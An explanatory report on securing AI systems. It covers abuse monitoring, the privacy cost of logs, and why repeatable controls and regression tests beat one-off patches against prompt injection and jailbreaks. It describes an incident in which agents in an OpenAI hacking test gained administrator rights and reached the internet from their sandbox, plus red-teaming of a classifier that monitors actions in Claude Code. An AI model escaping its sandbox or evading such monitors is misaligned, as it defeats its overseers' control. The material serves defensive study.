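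It makes more sense for the provider to match its response to the strength of the evidence. A single weak signal could lead to a lower rate limit or an identity check, which most honest customers can pass. Two independent signals could justify an urgent review by a person who can suspend the whole group. The provider can still block an individual request at once if a content classifier flags it, because one wrong refusal does little harm. Suspended customers need a quick way to appeal, particularly if someone has stolen their API key.

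### The privacy cost of logs

Looking for patterns across weeks and accounts requires keeping records of what people tell chatbots, which can include sensitive information. In the forwarded requests Anthropic described, one user had uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance, and others had revealed live passwords and a company's internal plans. These users thought they were using a Chinese model and probably didn't know that their data had reached Anthropic. To expose the forwarding, Anthropic also had to examine what they had written.

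Monitoring also covers many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity it had linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic considers it necessary to retain some data to identify misuse in biology. It reports that state-linked researchers had abused zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers.

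A provider can reduce the risk of keeping logs by storing different records for different periods. Detecting linked accounts mostly requires times, volumes, network addresses and payment details, so the provider can delete the text of prompts and outputs much earlier. It can keep a compact fingerprint of each prompt to find near-copies without storing the words, though a fingerprint can still reveal that someone sent a known text. Staff should be able to read the text only for a recorded reason, such as an alert from two signals. These limits also protect the provider, since stolen logs would give a thief customers' secrets and a ready-made set of training data.

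A provider can still do some monitoring without storing the text of conversations. A content classifier can check each exchange as it happens and save only the score, and rate limits require only usage counts. But without the text, the provider can't search old conversations after it discovers a new method of attack. It then has to rely on metadata, which proxy services and resellers can obscure by sending many people's requests through one account.

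These controls don't work if an attacker can run the model on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it without sending the developer any queries to screen, count or link, and they can remove the classifiers that came with it. NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have collected any number of answers without creating an account. Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, and if the makers of those models publish the weights, nobody can monitor how people use the copied abilities.

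## Why repeatable controls do better than one-off fixes

Suppose an email tricks a company's mail assistant into sending a contract to a stranger. The sender posed as an "external audit desk", so an administrator adds that phrase to the text filter. The next email uses "compliance office" instead and gets through. A mail server limit on which addresses the assistant can send to would have stopped both leaks, because every variant of the attack has to get a file to an outside address.

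A one-off fix blocks the attack that somebody reported. A repeatable control has four properties:

- It applies to every case by default, and any exception needs approval.
- It exists as code or configuration, so staff can review it, copy it to other systems and restore it.
- Tests of it run automatically after every change to the system.
- A named person owns it and has to deal with failed tests.

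Parameterised queries are a familiar example from database programming. The recipient limit has the first two properties as soon as the company installs it, but the company still has to write the tests and name an owner. Otherwise, a developer might later add a newsletter tool that sends mail through a different server, and the limit would no longer cover everything the assistant sends. Tests and an owner would make the phrase filter more reliable, but it would still block only one phrase.

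Repeatable controls do better than one-off fixes because attackers can vary an attack with little effort, the system around a fix keeps changing, and a fix that nobody retests can stop working without anyone noticing.

### Attackers vary their attacks cheaply

Some early defences were a single line added to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues recount that developers wrote that browsing was off, and attackers soon learned to write that it was on. In the competition they ran, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. A developer who blocked one attack a day would have needed about nine months to block those on spotlighting alone, and attackers could have written more in that time.

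*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences that rely on the model with one that doesn't. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. However the attacker phrased its request, the secret had to appear in an answer, where the filter could catch it. The test favours filters because a company can list its passwords for a filter to check, but it can't list every confidential fact it holds.

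Repairs to conventional software, too, often block only the reported case. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI agents repair 213 security flaws in C and C++ programs, giving each agent an input that triggered the flaw. They then tested the repairs with variants of that input, and with harmless inputs to check that the program still worked properly. The table shows the results for the three best agents.

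| Agent | Stops the reported attack | Stops the variants too | Also preserves normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

In one task, the agent enlarged the array that had overflowed, but other inputs still sent the same bad values into different arrays. The researchers chose flaws whose cause was some distance from the crash, so repairs made only at the crash site probably fail more often in these tasks than in general.

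PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a gap of this kind in a published release. The framework was supposed to run code from a local file only if the operator had allowed it. At least three places in the code could load such files, and the first repair guarded two but missed a third. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, found that the reported attack failed on version 4.6.31, but a harmless probe through the unguarded place still ran. That route later got its own entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, and version 4.6.32 closed it. Garware chose this case deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how common such gaps are.

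### Models, tools and settings change

A repair can stop working even if attackers do nothing new. Mitra used a program to develop jailbreaks against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models (*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, 2026). The attacks succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0 per cent on Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent on Gemma 4. The rise at Gemma 3 isn't statistically significant with only three runs per model, although every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

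*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Resistance to jailbreaks rose markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 then lost most of the gain. In Anthropic's September tests, however, Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5 at resisting instructions planted in coding tasks. An update can strengthen a model against one kind of attack and weaken it against another, so a company has to rerun its own tests rather than rely on a general claim that the new version is safer.

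Repairs written as instructions to a model are especially likely to fail when the model changes. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes repairs to skills, the instruction files that teach an agent how to do a task. The repairs reduced harmful results from 13 of 30 runs to 3. In one of those three runs, the repaired skill told the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script immediately. The same skill caused no harm with the other five models, so a company that switched from one of them to DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose that repair's protection. In the other two failures, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section, and the agents went straight to the publishing step.

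For applications with tools or private data, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends treating each model update as a security event. It also recommends testing updates to the document index for poisoning and permission errors.

### How a repair lapses unnoticed

The third step has less direct evidence, partly because a failure that nobody notices leaves no record. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual experiment in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. Randomness could also explain the failure, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Either way, the first day's pass was weak evidence that the code would stay safe.

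Version numbers can also give false assurance. CrewAI, another agent framework, had a flaw that let an agent write files outside its permitted folder. Third-party databases implied that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but Garware found the flaw in 1.11.0 and observed no violation in 1.11.1. A company running 1.11.0 that checked those databases would have wrongly considered itself protected. A harmless probe of the installed software would have revealed the flaw.

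### OpenAI's first repair in July 2026

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents in a hacking test had gained administrator rights over the internal service that fetched software packages. The staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. They blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI gives these times for what followed:

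| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt service comes online |
| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the service again |

The repair kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours, although the route it closed seems to have stayed closed. Untrusted code could still contact a service that could contact the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw in that service. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications when it made the repair.

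If OpenAI had replayed the June attack on 7 July, the repair would probably have looked successful, and the three failed attempts also suggested that it was. A better test would have checked the property OpenAI needed, which was that no code in the sandbox could reach the internet by any route. A capable agent could have spent several days trying to find such a route before the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI later removed the service from this environment, which eliminated every route through that service.

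OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but writes in its technical report that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once" (an invariant is a property that must always hold). Several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap, and someone may change a system without realising that it matters for security. OpenAI therefore wants organisations to have their own AI agents continuously try to break these guarantees and invariants.

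In August, OpenAI was still developing the tools for this, and its existing security teams were carrying out the first assessments. Continuous testing will find only the flaws that the testing agents can find, so those agents should be at least as capable as the ones the sandbox has to contain. The testing agents also need strict limits, or the tests could cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent.

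### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a repair and retest of the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code. Apollo is a UK company that tests AI models and the software that monitors them. In a two-week pilot, it worked with Anthropic as follows:

1. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. They covered general failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.
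2. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.
4. Apollo tested the new version on a held-out set, meaning attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

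The 2 per cent loss matters more than it may seem to, because it applies to a much larger group. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out attacks and the old version misses 12 per cent of them:

0.50 × 120 = 60 attacks newly caught

0.02 × 880 ≈ 18 attacks newly missed

The 18 new misses cancel nearly a third of the improvement of 60, leaving a net gain of 42. A team that retested only the old failures would have reported the full 60 because it would not have found the new misses.

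The improvement on the held-out attacks is evidence that the changes work more generally, because Anthropic couldn't write rules for attacks it hadn't seen. If Apollo had retested only the attacks it had shared, Anthropic could have improved the score by adding a rule for each one, and those rules would have done little against new attacks.

However, Apollo Research produced both sets, so the hidden attacks probably resemble the shared ones more than another attacker's would. The attacks were also artificial and designed to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use. A hidden set loses some of its value each time developers learn from the results, so it needs new attacks after a few rounds. Apollo expects to run further campaigns when a developer releases a new version of its monitor or when models become riskier.

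### Building a regression test from an incident

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google turns newly discovered attacks into tests. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it and assign it to an owner. They then generate variants and keep some apart for validation. The company with the mail assistant could do much the same after the contract leak:

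1. **Preserve the attack.** Staff save the email, the model version, the prompt and the tool settings, replacing real names and files with dummies. They also write down the rule that the attack broke, for example that files may go only to colleagues and listed suppliers.
2. **Generate variants.** They change the wording, language, file type and sender, and look for other tools that could send a file out. They keep the variants that succeed when the control is off.
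3. **Hide some from the developers.** Someone outside the development team keeps perhaps a third of the variants. That person should hold back whole types of attack, because a hidden email that differs from a visible one by a few words tests very little.
4. **Set a pass threshold.** The company decides before the run what result will stop a release, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to suit a deadline.
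5. **Run the test on each change.** The release software does this automatically and sends any failure to the control's owner.

The suite also needs harmless cases. If the mail server rejects every message, no contract can leak, and the test will look like a success. Garware therefore pairs each attack with an authorised action that must work, and counts the result as "inconclusive" if that action fails, whatever happened to the attack. For the mail assistant, the authorised action could be sending a dummy invoice to a listed supplier. Garware also deliberately broke the test software in several ways, and no real fault produced a false report of safety. Google also runs its tests with and without each defence, which separates the defence's effect from the model's own resistance.

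The right threshold depends on the control. One file sent to an unlisted address means the recipient limit has failed. A classifier will always miss some attacks, so the company has to compare the new version's result with the previous version's. If planted emails succeeded in 2 per cent of runs against the previous version, the company should expect about six successes in 300 independent runs even if nothing has changed. If it stops any release with 12 or more successes, it will wrongly stop about 2 per cent of harmless updates, but it will catch an update that doubles the success rate only about 54 per cent of the time. With 1,200 runs and a threshold of 35, it will wrongly stop about the same share of harmless updates but catch about 98 per cent of those that double the rate. Even zero successes only puts an upper bound on the rate, by the 3/n rule.

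*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen test suite whenever the model, prompt template or retrieval method changes, and after major updates to the documents. The suite checks for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, and doesn't require identical wording. The mail assistant needs different tests for different changes.

| Change | What might go wrong | Test |
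|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The model follows planted text that the old one ignored | All variants, several runs each |
| Edited system prompt | A line that discouraged risky actions disappears | All variants, plus harmless requests |
| New tool | Files leave by a route that the limit doesn't cover | Direct calls to every tool that can send data |
| Large update to shared documents | The assistant retrieves planted text or files that the user may not read | Searches from an account with few rights |
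| Edited supplier list or mail rules | The limit no longer applies to some recipients | Direct calls with unlisted addresses |

The company should also run the suite on a schedule, because the provider of a hosted model may change something without announcing it.

Some changes in behaviour don't break any written rule. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple way to find them. The company sends the same saved requests to the old and new versions and records each outcome as, for example, "answer", "refuse" or "ask a person". The drift is the share of requests whose outcome changes:

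D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

If 15 of 500 requests change, D is 3 per cent and staff have 15 cases to read, some of which may be improvements. The measure can't detect when a correct answer becomes wrong, because both count as "answer", so the company has to check accuracy separately.

### When a quick patch is right, and what upkeep costs

Urgent repairs are still worth making immediately. An administrator can block a phrase in minutes, while a recipient limit may take weeks to agree on and install. If the same malicious email is arriving in hundreds of inboxes, the block prevents harm in the meantime. Gavish says Google uses simple configuration changes for immediate threats because retraining a model takes longer. OpenAI's repair of 5 July also closed a dangerous route. It is a mistake, though, to treat the incident as finished after a quick patch. A company can guard against this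 by giving every such patch an owner and an expiry date, so that somebody has to replace it or justify keeping it.

A quick patch can also protect against more than the reported attack. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method that takes a few observed jailbreaks, generates many similar ones and retrains a filter on them. This made both the observed kinds of attack and other kinds substantially less successful, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Judging by the paper's published conclusion, the attacks in the test didn't adapt to the retrained filter, so a determined attacker might do better.

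Fixed test suites become outdated and can mislead developers, as Mitra's experiment shows. Attacks developed against other Gemma generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent of the time, while those developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time. A developer who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and replayed the old attacks would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0 per cent, although the new model was probably easier to attack. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the persistent set.

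However, a flaw in a shared control can expose every system that relies on it, as happened with OpenAI's package service. Google's central policy engine can quickly apply a new rule across the company's products, but a faulty rule could presumably spread just as quickly. A company can reduce this risk by trying each change on a small group first, keeping the previous version ready to restore, and backing up the most important controls with ones that work differently. For the mail assistant, a separate alert on large outgoing attachments would still work if someone emptied the supplier list or switched off the limit by mistake.

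Upkeep also takes money and staff time. Some controls, such as Progent, are expensive to run. Others need someone to regularly update the supplier list, investigate failed tests and remove saved attacks that no longer work on any version. A quick patch may be enough for a prototype that has no access to private data and that three people will use for a month.

How long testing takes depends mainly on how often the company looks for new attacks. In Mitra's experiment, replaying a saved collection of up to 288 attacks took about eight minutes, while developing a new collection took about four hours. The company could therefore replay its saved attacks after every change and search for new ones only when it adopts a new model or tool and on a fixed date every few months.
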